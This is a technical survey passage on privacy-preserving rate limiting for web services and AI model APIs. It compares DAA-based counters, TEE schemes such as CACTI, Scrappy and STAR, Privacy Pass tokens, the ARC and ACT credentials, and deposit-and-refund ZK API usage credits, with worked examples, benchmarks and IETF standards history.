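In *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018), Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues put the counter into a DAA basename. The search engine Cliqz improved its rankings with queries that users contributed anonymously, so one person could flood it with invented queries. The researchers chose DAA over the 2006 scheme because it had efficient implementations and had been extensively reviewed. They ran it entirely in software, without a TPM, and reported that the system was in production with a few million users.

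1. The issuer publishes a new group key every three days. The browser proves its identity with a long-lived key of its own and joins the group.
2. For each message, the browser picks an unused number below the cap. It combines this number with a digest of the message and the current window to form a basename, and signs the message under it.
3. The browser sends the message, basename and signature through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address.
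4. The collector checks the basename against the message and the clock, verifies the signature, and drops the message if its tag has appeared before.

The digest allows different caps for different content. In the paper's example for Cliqz, a user may contribute five queries a day but the same query only once a day. The browser signs each message twice, once under each rule.

The count is kept in the browser's own storage, where the user can change it. Turning it back only produces repeated tags, so the collector does not have to trust the user's machine. Enrolment does have to be difficult, and Catarineu and colleagues assume that creating many identities would not be worthwhile for an attacker.

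Unlike the zero-knowledge construction, this one reveals the counter, because the verifier needs the whole basename to check a DAA signature. Counting upwards would show how many messages a user had already sent, so the browser uses the numbers in random order. Some information still leaks. Two messages with the same basename and different tags must come from different people, and someone who has used 95 of 100 numbers has only five left. The paper judges linking infeasible when tens of thousands of people contribute and finds no way to exploit the remaining leak, but it concedes that the scheme does not meet the standard definition of unlinkability.

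When the group key changes, everyone gets new credentials and therefore a new allowance. The period a cap covers must therefore be shorter than the life of a key. With three-day keys, the collector could enforce a daily cap but not a monthly one.

The cryptography caused little of the delay. Sending took at most 0.23 seconds for 95% of messages without Tor, and at most 3.25 seconds with it. A three-second delay hardly matters for data collection, but someone waiting for a chatbot would notice it.

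### CACTI: a trusted counter on the user's machine

*CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2020) has the user's own processor attest to the count instead of using tags. It was designed to let people who can prove a modest rate of use skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to slow down automated visitors.

1. A provisioning authority confirms that the user's computer has a genuine TEE running CACTI's code. It then issues the TEE a signing key for EPID, Intel's variant of DAA.
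2. The website sends the current time and a limit, such as no more than 100 visits since midnight.
3. The TEE counts the earlier visits on its list. If the number is within the limit, the TEE adds the new time and signs a statement that the check succeeded, without disclosing the number.
4. The website verifies the signature. A visitor who cannot supply one gets a CAPTCHA.

The website stores nothing about its visitors. It can also choose any starting time, so it could always ask about the past 24 hours. Tags tied to fixed windows can't cover a rolling period like this, so a user with a daily cap of 100 could send 100 requests just before midnight and 100 more just after.

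A TEE has too little protected memory for a long history, so CACTI keeps the timestamps in an ordinary database on the user's disk. To detect tampering, it hashes each list of timestamps into a chain, so changing or removing an entry changes the final hash. A tree of hashes then combines all the lists into one value, which the TEE encrypts together with the current reading of a hardware counter that only goes up. If the user restores an old copy of the database, its saved reading no longer matches the counter.

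The prototype omits the hardware counter because the programming toolkit did not support it, so the published timings exclude it. A complete version might also run into a hardware limit, since CACTI needs one counter increment for every proof and, according to Nakatsuka and colleagues, Intel's SGX allows only 100 per day or per restart. Skipping a hundred puzzles a day would be enough for most people, but a program calling an AI model could use up the allowance in minutes.

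The design assumes that every TEE follows the protocol and that nobody can break into one. An attacker who extracted a signing key could sign any number of false statements. The website could not tell that they all came from one device, because CACTI's signatures are unlinkable and carry no tags.

### Scrappy: a cap that survives a stolen key

In the 2024 paper *Scrappy*, Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on the user's hardware. They wanted to use a periodic k-times scheme, but security chips do not normally support the arithmetic it needs. Scrappy instead uses DAA signatures, which many TPMs can already make, with a basename made from the website's domain name and the window.

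1. The issuer checks the TPM's endorsement certificate and grants one credential per chip.
2. The website sends its current window, for example 10:00 to 11:00.
3. The user's software checks that this window covers the present time, and that it has not already signed for this website and window.
4. The TPM signs, and the website verifies the signature and refuses it if the tag is already in its log.

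Scrappy allows each device one request per website per time window, and both sides keep logs rather than a counter. The prototype used one-minute windows. A cap of 100 requests a day would become one request every 14.4 minutes, so the hospital pharmacist with three questions might have to wait before asking the second and again before the third. Scrappy lists this waiting among its limitations.

In return, an attacker gains very little by stealing a key. The thief and the chip's owner would produce the same tag, and the website would accept only the first to arrive. An attacker who also extracted the chip's endorsement key would still get only one credential for it. To exceed the cap, an attacker needs keys from many devices.

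Users' privacy has no such protection, because a thief with the signing key can compute the chip's tag for any website and window and use it to find the owner's past requests in a log. Versions were also built for a USB security token and an Android phone. The phone version is weaker because its signing key is briefly exposed in ordinary memory, and because the phone's evidence that it is a distinct device appears to depend on a key that many phones share. Anyone who extracted that shared key could enrol phones that do not exist.

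### STAR: the trusted hardware moves to the server

STAR, which several of the same researchers published in 2026, puts the TEE in the service's data centre. Its main purpose is to defend websites against floods of requests. Zero-knowledge proofs and DAA signatures take milliseconds to verify, so attackers could overload a service by making it check invalid ones. Instead of such a proof, a STAR user sends the secret itself, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it, and the TEE checks it.

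Registration happens once:

1. The user sends proof of identity to the service, along with a fresh encryption key that only the TEE can read.
2. The service checks that this person has not registered before.
3. The TEE picks a random user number, uid, and computes an authentication code for it with a secret key of its own. It encrypts both under the user's key, so the service passes on a credential that it cannot read.

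Each request then works as follows:

1. The user encrypts the window t, the counter and the credential to the TEE's public key.
2. The TEE decrypts them. It checks the authentication code, that the counter is below K, and that t is the current window.
3. It computes h = Hash(t, cnt, uid) and gives only h to the service.
4. The service refuses the request if h is already on its list, and otherwise stores h and lets the request through.

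STAR keeps the counter on the user's device, so the TEE has no per-user records. A more obvious design would store a count for every user inside the TEE, but repeated use of one record would then reveal a returning user, because a server's operator can observe which parts of memory a program uses even when it cannot read them. Known ways to hide the access pattern, such as reading every record each time, are slow.

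Tags also make it easy to divide the work among S servers. The remainder of h divided by S determines which server handles the request, so a repeated tag always goes to the same server, and each server needs only its own share of the list.

| System | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catarineu and colleagues | 5 ms in a browser, 0.4 ms as a native program | 6.8 ms | 16.4 kB, padded to hide the message's length |
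| CACTI (Nakatsuka and colleagues) | 212 ms with 10,000 stored timestamps | 27.3 ms | 1.92 kB in both directions |
| Scrappy (Akama and colleagues, 2024) | 243 ms on a TPM, 26 ms on a phone, 2,771 ms on a USB token | 84.1 ms | 679 bytes in both directions, including a 261-byte signature |
| STAR (Akama and colleagues, 2026) | 0.087 ms | 0.072 ms | 192 bytes |

These figures come from different machines, and some include database work. For a fairer comparison, the STAR team ran software versions of Scrappy and of ARC, a credential scheme that needs no special hardware, on the same cloud server as STAR. One processor core checked 13,900 requests a second with STAR, about 28 times as many as with ARC (493) and 75 times as many as with Scrappy (185). Scrappy's check took 5.4 ms in this test but 84.1 ms in the original paper, so differences in code and hardware explain much of the spread in the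 table.

For a daily quota, the slower schemes would be fast enough. A million users sending 100 requests a day each would average about 1,160 requests a second. On the test server, that load would occupy one core with STAR, three with ARC and seven with Scrappy, plus spare capacity for busy hours. STAR's speed matters more during a flood of requests. In the prototype, a core could reject 12,000 replayed requests a second but complete only 4,920 of the handshakes that open an encrypted web connection.

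Akama and colleagues treat hardware tampering and leaks through timing or the processor's cache as out of scope. They looked for memory use that depends on secrets and found none that mattered, but they ran this analysis outside SGX because the tools do not work inside it. They rely on Tor to prevent tracking by IP address, and assume that the service can stop one person from registering twice. They also assume that users' clocks are accurate, because a slightly fast or slow clock could make its owner recognisable.

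STAR's exclusion of hardware attacks matters more than it may seem, because its TEE belongs to the service, which might gain from linking requests, whereas CACTI's belongs to the user, who would gain from breaking the cap. Every STAR request contains the user's permanent number, encrypted under the TEE's public key. A service that extracted the matching private key could decrypt all the requests it had recorded and sort them by user. The zero-knowledge construction gives the provider no such key.

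## Tokens and credentials that need no special hardware

The IETF's Privacy Pass working group has considered three designs for capping usage anonymously with cryptography alone, without a TPM or TEE. Privacy Pass gives each user a batch of single-use tokens. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) give each user one credential with a fixed number of uses, and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) give each user a hidden balance to spend. Only Privacy Pass is a finished standard. The group dropped ARC in July 2026 because a future quantum computer could link ARC users' past requests.

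### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass counts tokens when it hands them out. With a cap of 100 requests a day, a user collects up to 100 tokens each day and spends one per request:

1. The user's software picks a random 32-byte string for each token and blinds it, for example with the RSA method described earlier.
2. The attester, which knows the user, confirms that the user has not yet had the day's 100 tokens. The issuer then signs the blinded strings.
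3. The software removes the blinding. Each token now consists of a string and a valid signature on it, and the issuer has seen neither.
4. The user sends one token with each request. The verifier checks the signature, looks for the string on its list of spent tokens, and accepts the request if the string is new.

The verifier uses the string as the tag and refuses any token it has seen before. Once a user has spent all 100 tokens, the attester refuses requests for more until the next day.

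This limits how many tokens a user receives in a day, but not how many the user spends. A token stays valid for as long as the issuer's key does, so someone could collect 100 tokens a day for ten days and spend all 1,000 in an hour. To prevent this, the issuer has to change its key in every window or give its tokens an expiry date. Cloudflare also points out that nobody can cancel a user's remaining tokens after an attack, and that two websites can link a user's visits if the user spends the same token at both.

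Tokens can use a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF) instead of RSA. The issuer has a secret key k. The user sends H(x)ʳ, where x is the token's string, r is a random number and H hashes to a group element. The issuer returns H(x)ʳᵏ, and the user raises this to the power 1/r to get H(x)ᵏ. The issuer also proves that it used the k that matches its published key, and one proof can cover a whole batch. VOPRF tokens are smaller than RSA tokens and faster to issue, but only someone who has k can check them.

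According to Cloudflare, the RSA version is the most widely used. In April 2026, engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote that they were using work from two unfinished Privacy Pass drafts in production. These drafts let a token carry extra public information. In *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts*, Wood (2026) asked them which extension they were using and suggested that the Privacy Pass group at least finish the one for expiry dates. The group's list of documents, *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, also includes a February 2026 draft that lets users request many tokens at once.

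### ARC: one credential, many tags

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a user obtains once and can then present up to N times in each window. It resembles the periodic k-times schemes of the previous section but uses ordinary elliptic curves without pairings.

The issuer has three private numbers, x₀, x₁ and x₂. The user picks a random secret m and sends it inside a commitment, so the issuer never sees it. The resulting credential is m together with two group elements, U and U′, that satisfy

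U′ = U^(x₀ + x₁m + x₂c),

where c is a hash of a public string that both sides know. This is a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that only a holder of the private numbers can produce or check.

For each request:

1. The user's software takes the next unused counter i, starting from 0, and stops if i has reached N.
2. It raises U and U′ to a fresh random power and masks the results, so that the credential looks different every time.
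3. It computes the tag from m, i and a public string called the context, such as "provider, Monday".
4. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer authenticated m, that the tag contains this m, and that i is at least 0 and below N.
5. The verifier checks the proof with the private numbers and refuses the request if the tag is already on its list.

The tag is

tag = T^(1/(m + i)), where T = H(context).

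Yun and colleagues write the same formula additively, as (m1 + nonce)^(-1) * generatorT. Every request in a window uses the same T and the counter appears only in the exponent, so the user can keep the counter secret, unlike in the DAA-based scheme for browsers. The proof is also simple, because the user must show that raising the tag to the power m + i gives T.

This example uses the same small group as the earlier ones, the powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents reduced modulo 11. Suppose Monday's context hashes to 4, the cap is 3, and a user's secret is 3.

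| Counter i | m + i | 1/(m + i) mod 11 | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4⁴ = 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4³ = 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 4⁹ = 13 |

The verifier receives 3, 18 and 13, which have no obvious connection. A fourth request would have to repeat one of them.

A new context produces a new T and therefore N new tags. If the context includes the date, the cap resets every midnight without the user returning to the issuer. The same credential also works at several verifiers, each with its own context and cap, and the verifiers cannot link its uses. Requests do not depend on one another, so a program can send fifty at once with fifty different counters.

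### The dispute over the counter

Early versions of ARC sent the counter i in the clear. This kept the proof short because the verifier could check directly that i was below N. But a visible counter also makes requests easier to link, as in the DAA-based scheme for browsers.

*IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025) records that in July 2025 Cathie Yun asked the group whether the counter should be public or hidden. A participant argued for hiding it and said this was possible even for caps that are not powers of two, but Yun was not convinced by the method. By the time of IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) that September, ARC's designers were working on a proof to hide the counter, and warned that it would affect the amount of computation needed for verification.

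The February 2026 version hides the counter in a commitment and adds a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. The user splits the counter into a sum of fixed weights, commits separately to a value for each weight (1 if used, 0 if not), and proves that each value is 0 or 1. For a cap of 100, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 36, which add up to 99, so no combination can reach 100. The counter 37, for example, is 36 + 1.

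The proof gets longer with the number of weights, which grows with the logarithm of the cap. By Yun and colleagues' size formula, a presentation takes 1,260 bytes with a cap of 100 and 1,647 bytes with a cap of 1,000. In Cloudflare's October 2025 test, which used ARC without the range proof, a presentation took 288 bytes.

### ACT: a hidden balance

Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, list private access to AI models through web APIs among the intended uses of ACT. An ACT credential contains a balance b and a secret tag k. To issue one, the issuer decides on the balance and signs it together with a commitment to k that the user has sent. To spend s credits:

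1. The user reveals k and s. The user proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed a credential containing k, and that its balance is at least s. The user also sends a commitment to a new secret tag.
2. The verifier refuses the request if k is already on its list. Otherwise it stores k and checks the proof.
3. The verifier signs a new credential with the balance b − s and returns it with the response. It can also give back some of the s credits, which is useful if a request costs less than expected.
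4. The user's software completes the new credential and uses it for the next request.

When a user spends s from a balance of b, the verifier learns s but not the remaining balance, b − s. It can still compute a commitment to the remaining balance, because commitments allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. If C = gᵇhʳ is a commitment to b, then C/gˢ is a commitment to b − s, and anyone who knows s can do that division without knowing b. A range proof ensures that b − s is not negative.

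Each credential works only once, so a user must wait for the change before spending again. If someone copies a credential to a second computer, both copies contain the same k, and the verifier accepts only the first to arrive. This makes sharing a credential harder, but it also slows honest users. If a model takes 20 seconds to answer and the change arrives with the answer, one credential allows only three requests a minute. A program that needs to send many requests at once must hold several credentials, each with its own balance.

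A user can also lose credits when a connection drops. Spending a credential immediately invalidates it, so if the reply containing the change never arrives, the user has nothing left to spend. The verifier may store the change and resend it, but Schlesinger and Meunier allow it to delete the change after a timeout, and the user then needs a new credential from the issuer. A verifier can also deliberately withhold the change to block an abuser, but an honest user whose change is withheld has no remedy.

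ACT handles time periods differently from ARC. An ACT credential can be tied to a period, but the user must then get a new one for each period, so the issuer sees every user once per period.

In *ACT Update*, a May presentation, Schlesinger (2026) proposed hiding other values in the credential besides the balance. For example, a hidden access tier could set how many credits the holder may spend at once. The user would prove that a spend was within the tier's limit without revealing the tier, so customers with different caps could share the same anonymity set.

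### What the schemes cost

Cloudflare implemented all of these schemes with the same software library and measured them in October 2025. The table gives Cloudflare's results for an allowance of 1,000 uses and totals calculated from them.

| Scheme | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Server time per request | Total server time for 1,000 uses | Data per request | Total data for 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
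| Privacy Pass with blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 0.04 ms | 2.73 s | 300 bytes | 812 kB |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 99 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.16 s | 96 bytes | 160 kB |
| ARC without the range proof | 1.35 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.74 s | 288 bytes | 289 kB |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.79 ms | 1.79 s | 2,008 bytes in both directions | 2,008 kB |

Issuing 1,000 uses is about 70 times as fast with ARC as with VOPRF tokens, but the server takes about 13 times as long to process each request. With tokens, the issuer makes a separate signature for every request in advance, and the verifier only has to check it. With a credential, the issuer signs once, but the user must prove with every request that a new tag comes from the signed credential, without revealing the credential. Making and checking that proof takes computation. ACT needs still more, because the user must also prove that the balance is sufficient and the server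 must sign a new credential each time.

Which scheme takes the least server time therefore depends on how much of their allowance people use. If users collect all 1,000 VOPRF tokens in advance, the issuer does 99 ms of work per user, even for those who send only ten requests. On Cloudflare's figures, ARC takes less server time than VOPRF tokens only for users who send fewer than about 140 requests. The range proof would shift the balance further towards VOPRF.

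All of this overhead is small for an AI provider. A million users making 100 requests a day each would keep about two processor cores busy with ACT, or just over three with blind RSA, including issuance. Running the model would take far more computing power. The choice between the schemes depends more on whether users need to send requests in parallel, who issues the credentials, and how long users' privacy has to last.

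### When the issuer and the AI provider are different bodies

Blind RSA tokens are publicly verifiable, meaning anyone with the issuer's public key can check them. VOPRF tokens, ARC and ACT are privately verifiable, so the verifier needs the issuer's private key.

Suppose a consumer organisation issues credentials that three AI companies accept. With blind RSA, the companies can check tokens with the organisation's public key but cannot make them. With ARC or ACT, each company would have to hold the private key. Any of them could then make unlimited credentials for use at the other two, and a leak at one company would break the cap at all three. Users would still be unlinkable, because these schemes are designed to protect them even if the issuer and verifier share everything they know.

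Schlesinger and Meunier require the same body to run the issuer and the verifier. When an AI company issues credentials for its own models, private verification does little harm, because the company would only hurt itself by forging them.

Publicly verifiable versions of ARC and ACT are possible with BBS signatures, which let a user prove facts about signed values without revealing the values. Checking a BBS signature with only a public key requires pairings, as does the DAA scheme described earlier. Yun and colleagues avoided pairings because software and hardware support them less widely than ordinary elliptic curves. They also considered versions of BBS that work without pairings but need the private key, and judged that these required more analysis before they could be deployed safely. ACT uses such a version, so the same concern applies to it.

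### Quantum computers and old records

An attacker with a large quantum computer could factor RSA numbers and compute discrete logarithms, and so forge tokens and credentials in all of these schemes. Providers can replace the schemes before such a computer exists. Privacy is more urgent, because stored requests, like stored DAA signatures, might become linkable later.

In *Late binding with PQ privacy*, Patton (2026) compared the schemes on this point for the working group. (PQ means post-quantum, or secure against quantum computers.) He wrote that large quantum computers might arrive as early as 2029.

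Blind RSA keeps past use unlinkable. The issuer saw a blinded message x·rᵉ when it issued a token, and the verifier later saw x. For any blinded message and any token, exactly one value of r would connect them, so the issuer's records are equally consistent with every possible match. No amount of computing power can narrow down the matches. VOPRF tokens have the same property. ACT does too, because the issuer sees only a commitment gᵏhʳ, which could contain any k.

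ARC does not, because all of a user's tags contain the same secret m. In the toy example, the verifier received the tags 3, 18 and 13. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can work out that these tags are 4 raised to the powers 4, 3 and 9. Inverting these exponents modulo 11 gives 3, 4 and 5. In a real group, where secrets are random numbers of about 256 bits, values this close together almost certainly belong to one user.

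This would link a user's requests to each other, but not directly to the user's name, because the commitment sent at issuance still hides m. The links may still expose the user, because one revealing request, like the hospital pharmacist's complaint, can identify the sender of all the others. Patton argued that any new scheme should at least keep past use unlinkable, even if a quantum computer could forge its credentials. He reasoned that token forgery is unlikely to be among the first quantum attacks, because impersonating a major website would be far more valuable.

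### The size of post-quantum replacements

A scheme that also resists forgery needs different mathematics, and the known options are large or incomplete. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) surveys them.

| Approach | Data the user sends | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard post-quantum signature with a general-purpose proof | 112 kB | 660 ms to make the proof | Size and speed |
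| Blind signature from lattices | 22 kB, or 48 kB if only the issuer can verify it | About 20 s to prepare a request for a signature and 10 s to check it | Slow issuance |
| Full credential from lattices | Just under 80 kB | Less than 500 ms to present | No built-in limit on uses |
| Blind signature from a newer proof method, VOLE-in-the-Head | 7.5 kB | Less than 50 ms | Not yet a full credential scheme |

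The first row shows the prototype setting that Cloudflare chose as a compromise between size and speed. Other settings produced 173 kB in 300 ms, or about half that size in 4.8 seconds. Even with the compromise setting, the output is nearly 400 times as large as an ARC presentation without its range proof.

Much of the computation goes into proving facts about hash functions. Standard hash functions are slow to handle inside a zero-knowledge proof. Researchers have designed ones that are faster in these proofs, but they are newer and cryptographers have studied them less.

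Cloudflare considers figures like these impractical for ordinary web traffic, where milliseconds matter. They might be more acceptable for AI models, because a long prompt can be hundreds of kilobytes and an answer often takes several seconds. But the approaches also lack features that a cap needs. Unlike ARC, none can turn one credential into separate unlinkable tags for different verifiers. A post-quantum ACT would also need a way to subtract from a hidden balance.

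### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

The working group had adopted ARC by February 2026. In April, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposed using ARC to limit automated visitors to websites without identifying them individually.

In May, Patton presented a possible repair by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù called "everlasting ARC". It replaces the secret m with a random polynomial f of degree N. The user commits to f at issuance and computes each tag as f(H(context) + i). Determining a polynomial of degree N requires N + 1 points, so after N tags the next one could still have any value. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power therefore cannot tell whether two tags came from the same polynomial.

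With this protection, the limit N covers all of the credential's uses, in every window and at every verifier. A credential that allowed 100 requests a day for 30 days would need a polynomial of degree 3,000. Messages would stay about the same size, but computation would grow in proportion to N, whereas in ordinary ARC it grows with the logarithm of N. Patton concluded that the method was not useful for high limits, and noted that nobody had yet completed a full security analysis. He suggested that it might suit ACT better, where the polynomial would produce only the first tag at each verifier and the usual exchange of credentials would handle later requests.

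On 22 July 2026, the group stopped work on ARC. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the official record of the main draft, says that the group had not managed to develop an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability and wanted to focus on alternatives that could offer it. The draft expired on 3 September. ARC's cap and unlinkability still hold against anyone without a quantum computer, but a provider that adopted it now would have no standard to follow and would create records that someone might later be able to link.

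### What the group is considering now

ACT has the property that ARC lacked, but its February 2026 version was an individual draft that no IETF group had adopted. The draft was due to expire on 17 August. Schlesinger's earlier presentation, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents, and that the Chrome and Firefox teams were looking at how the web could use such technology. Cloudflare has also published a working demonstration in which an AI agent receives three credits and spends them at a website.

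The IETF (2026) proceedings for July list two technical presentations in the Privacy Pass session. One was about "reverse flow", in which the server issues a new token in its reply to a request. The other was about Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), in which one organisation vouches for a user and a second controls access. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Meunier, 2026) describes how the second organisation can adjust each user's rate limit in response to their behaviour.

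*MoLE Protocols* (2026), by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, proposes ways to build it. A user first obtains an endorsement from an "anchor", which corresponds to the attester. The user then shows the endorsement to a "moderator", which acts as both issuer and verifier, and proves that it came from one of the anchors the moderator trusts, without revealing which one. Each endorsement works only once. In exchange, the moderator issues its own credential, which can use ACT or one of two variants of Privacy Pass.

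This could let an AI company rely on an outside body as the anchor without sharing a private key. The company would issue and check its own ACT credentials. Alternatively, a user could prove possession of an existing digital identity document. But Schlesinger and colleagues warn that there may be no limit on how many endorsements one person can obtain unless the document's issuer takes part. Their draft, dated 6 July 2026, is also an individual proposal. They say its protocols are not final, and part of the cryptography for endorsements depends on a document that was still incomplete.

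## Metering AI model use without accounts

Any of the schemes above could count page views, because pages cost about the same to serve. AI use is harder to meter because requests vary enormously in cost, and a conversation can link a user's requests even when the credential does not. In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits* addressed the varying costs with deposits and refunds, but the services available today work differently.

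### Why model requests are hard to count

A cap of 100 requests a day could allow one user a thousand times as much computation as another, because some requests need far more computation than others. In the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, a participant contrasted a request for a 10,000-word essay with one to translate a two-word greeting. Many other tasks are searches that continue until the model finds an answer. The participant estimated that a model sometimes needs 100 tokens to think, sometimes 5,000 and occasionally 100,000.

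Nobody knows the cost of a request until the model has finished. A provider with accounts can add the cost to the customer's bill afterwards. An anonymous user has no bill, so the provider needs a guarantee in advance that the user can pay for the most expensive answer possible. The same participant needed a budget of more than $5 to send a request through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, although the average request cost about a cent.

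AI agents often send many model requests at once while carrying out a task. ACT can charge varying amounts, but an agent would need a separate balance for each request in progress.

A conversation uses up an allowance faster than the same number of separate questions. A model usually keeps no memory between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation with each new question. If each question and its answer add 500 text tokens, the program resends 9,500 text tokens of earlier conversation with the twentieth question. By then it has resent 95,000 in total, although the finished conversation is only 10,000 long.

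Many API customers are companies that serve their own users. If the pharmacist's hospital buys access and builds an assistant for its staff, the provider's cap applies to the hospital. An anonymous credential on the hospital's server would hide the hospital's identity from the provider, but the hospital could still identify the pharmacist. The pharmacist would need a credential on their own device to have an individual anonymous quota, perhaps with the hospital as attester.

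### Who the user is, and what stays unlinkable

Depending on the design, a "per-user" cap may apply to a device, a subscription or a deposit of money. One person may have several of each.

Designers also have to decide whether to make individual requests or whole sessions unlinkable. In a conversation, each request contains the previous one word for word, so the provider can match them without looking at the credentials. The practical choice is then to make sessions unlinkable, where a session is one conversation or task. The provider can link requests within a session but can't link one session to another.

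Session-level unlinkability keeps the pharmacist's questions about the drugs, the ward manager and the seizures separate if each is asked in its own conversation, but no credential can separate questions asked in the same conversation. An agent that works all day on one company's software may amount to one very long session.

Metering by session also means the server does not have to check a proof with every request. The user can present an anonymous credential once and receive a temporary key for the rest of the session, and the provider can count use under that key in the usual way.

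### ZK API usage credits

Crapis and Buterin posted their proposal on a research forum for Ethereum, the blockchain Buterin co-founded. They wanted to let a user deposit money once and then make thousands of API calls that nobody could link to the user or to each other. "ZK" stands for zero knowledge.

1. The user's software picks a secret key k and computes ID = Hash(k). The user deposits an amount D in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money under fixed rules. The contract adds the ID to a public list.
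2. For each request, the software takes the next ticket index i, starting from 0. The server may charge at most C_max per request.
3. The user proves in zero knowledge that their ID is on the list, that the server has signed refunds adding up to R, and that (i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R.
4. The server checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used the ticket before. It then runs the model.
5. The server signs a refund for the difference between C_max and the actual cost. The user's software keeps the refund for use in later proofs.

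The inequality, called the solvency rule, counts every request so far, including the new one, at the maximum cost, then adds back the refunds. The user proves that the total is covered without revealing which refunds they hold, so the server cannot recognise the user by the refunds it gave them.

Suppose a user deposits $100 and the maximum charge per request is $0.20. Without refunds, the user can make 100 / 0.20 = 500 requests. If each request costs only $0.05, the server refunds $0.15 each time. After 500 refunds, R is $75, and the rule allows 175 / 0.20 = 875 requests in total, or 375 more. Those requests also earn refunds, so if each refund arrives before the next request, the user can make 1,997 requests in total, almost the 2,000 that $100 would buy at $0.05 each.

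Refunds matter more when costs vary widely. If a request can cost up to $5 but costs one cent on average, a $100 deposit would cover only 20 requests without refunds, but about 9,500 with them. The user could still have at most 20 requests in progress at once, because each ties up $5 until its refund arrives. An agent that sends requests in parallel therefore needs a deposit well above its expected spending.

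Crapis and Buterin don't specify whether each refund carries a unique number. Each refund would need one, and the proof would have to show that no number appears twice. Otherwise, a user could count the same refund repeatedly.

The ticket index never resets, and neither the solvency rule nor the ticket contains a date. The deposit therefore caps total spending and the number of requests in progress, but not daily use, so a user who deposits $100 could spend it all in an hour.

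### What happens when a user reuses a ticket

To prevent reuse, the scheme relies on a rate-limiting nullifier (RLN), a tag that comes with part of the user's secret key. For ticket i, the user's software computes a = Hash(k, i) and sends Hash(a) as the tag. It also hashes the message M to a number x and sends

y = k + a · x.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope a that crosses the vertical axis at k. Each request reveals one point on the line, (x, y), and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the user calculated it correctly. One point does not determine a line, so if the server receives (2, 13), for example, k could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 11 with a slope of 1.

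If the user sends a different message with the same ticket, the tag repeats and the server gets a second point on the same line. Say it is (5, 22). The slope is then

a = (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3,

and k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime.

Whoever finds k can claim the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. They can also compute Hash(k, i) for every earlier ticket and so recognise all the user's past requests. As in older schemes, an honest user who reuses a ticket by mistake could be penalised. Resending an identical message after a dropped connection is safe, because the server only receives the same point again.

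The tags are outputs of a hash function, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers much better than discrete logarithms do, so stored tags should not become linkable as ARC's would. Crapis and Buterin give no measurements of how long the proofs take. When the blockchain project Zeko built a demo of the proposal, it left out the rate limiting and slashing because they would have made the system more complex and the proofs slower.

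### A running total that linked its owner

In the first version, the proof has to check the server's signature on every refund, so it grows with each one. Crapis and Buterin's second version replaces the list of signed refunds with one encrypted total, E(R). The server adds each new refund to the total without decrypting it, signs the result and sends it back, and the user includes it in the next request.

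In the forum discussion, a former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found a serious flaw in the scheme. The server signed an encrypted total, and the user sent that same encrypted total back with the next request. The server could not read the total, but it could recognise it and so link each request to the one before. In a simulation, the engineer recovered each user's whole chain of requests from the server's records alone.

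The fix is to disguise the total before every request. If the user's total R is stored in a commitment C = gᴿhˢ, where s is random, the user can multiply C by hᵗ for a new random t. The result still commits to R but looks unrelated to C. The user must then prove in zero knowledge that the new commitment matches one the server signed, which requires a signature scheme that allows this change. The engineer suggested blind signatures or BBS+ signatures.

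Crapis and Buterin's second version adds the disguise but no longer supports parallel requests. If a user sends three requests at once with the same old total, the server returns three new totals, each containing only one of the three refunds. Someone has to combine them before the user can spend all the money. For now, users of this design can send parallel requests only if they keep a growing list of refunds instead of a compact total.

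### Fixed prices instead of refunds

The same engineer proposed removing refunds. The user would choose a maximum answer length from a few fixed classes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 text tokens, and pay a flat price for it. Prompts would have length classes too. All requests with the same prompt and answer classes would look identical for billing, and the proofs would become much simpler.

Fixed prices also mean that users don't have to trust the server to report what each request cost. With refunds, only the server reports that cost. If it overstates the cost and keeps part of the refund, an anonymous user cannot dispute the charge without giving up their anonymity.

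The disadvantage is that users pay for capacity they do not use. An answer of 600 text tokens needs the 1,024 class, so the user pays for 424 that the model never produces. The engineer estimated the extra cost at 20% to 40%. A reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion put it at about 100 times the real cost, citing the cent that an average request cost and the $5 budget it needed. (Those two figures would actually make it 500 times.)

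The estimates differ mainly because they assume different uses. Someone who wants a short summary can guess its length and choose a class slightly above it. Someone who wants a mathematical proof may not know whether the model will need 100 text tokens or 100,000, and would have to pay for 100,000 every time or risk an incomplete answer. Another participant suggested telling the model its budget in the prompt, which works better for an essay than for a search of unknown length. Fixed classes therefore suit ordinary chat, but agents and reasoning tasks need refunds or something similar.

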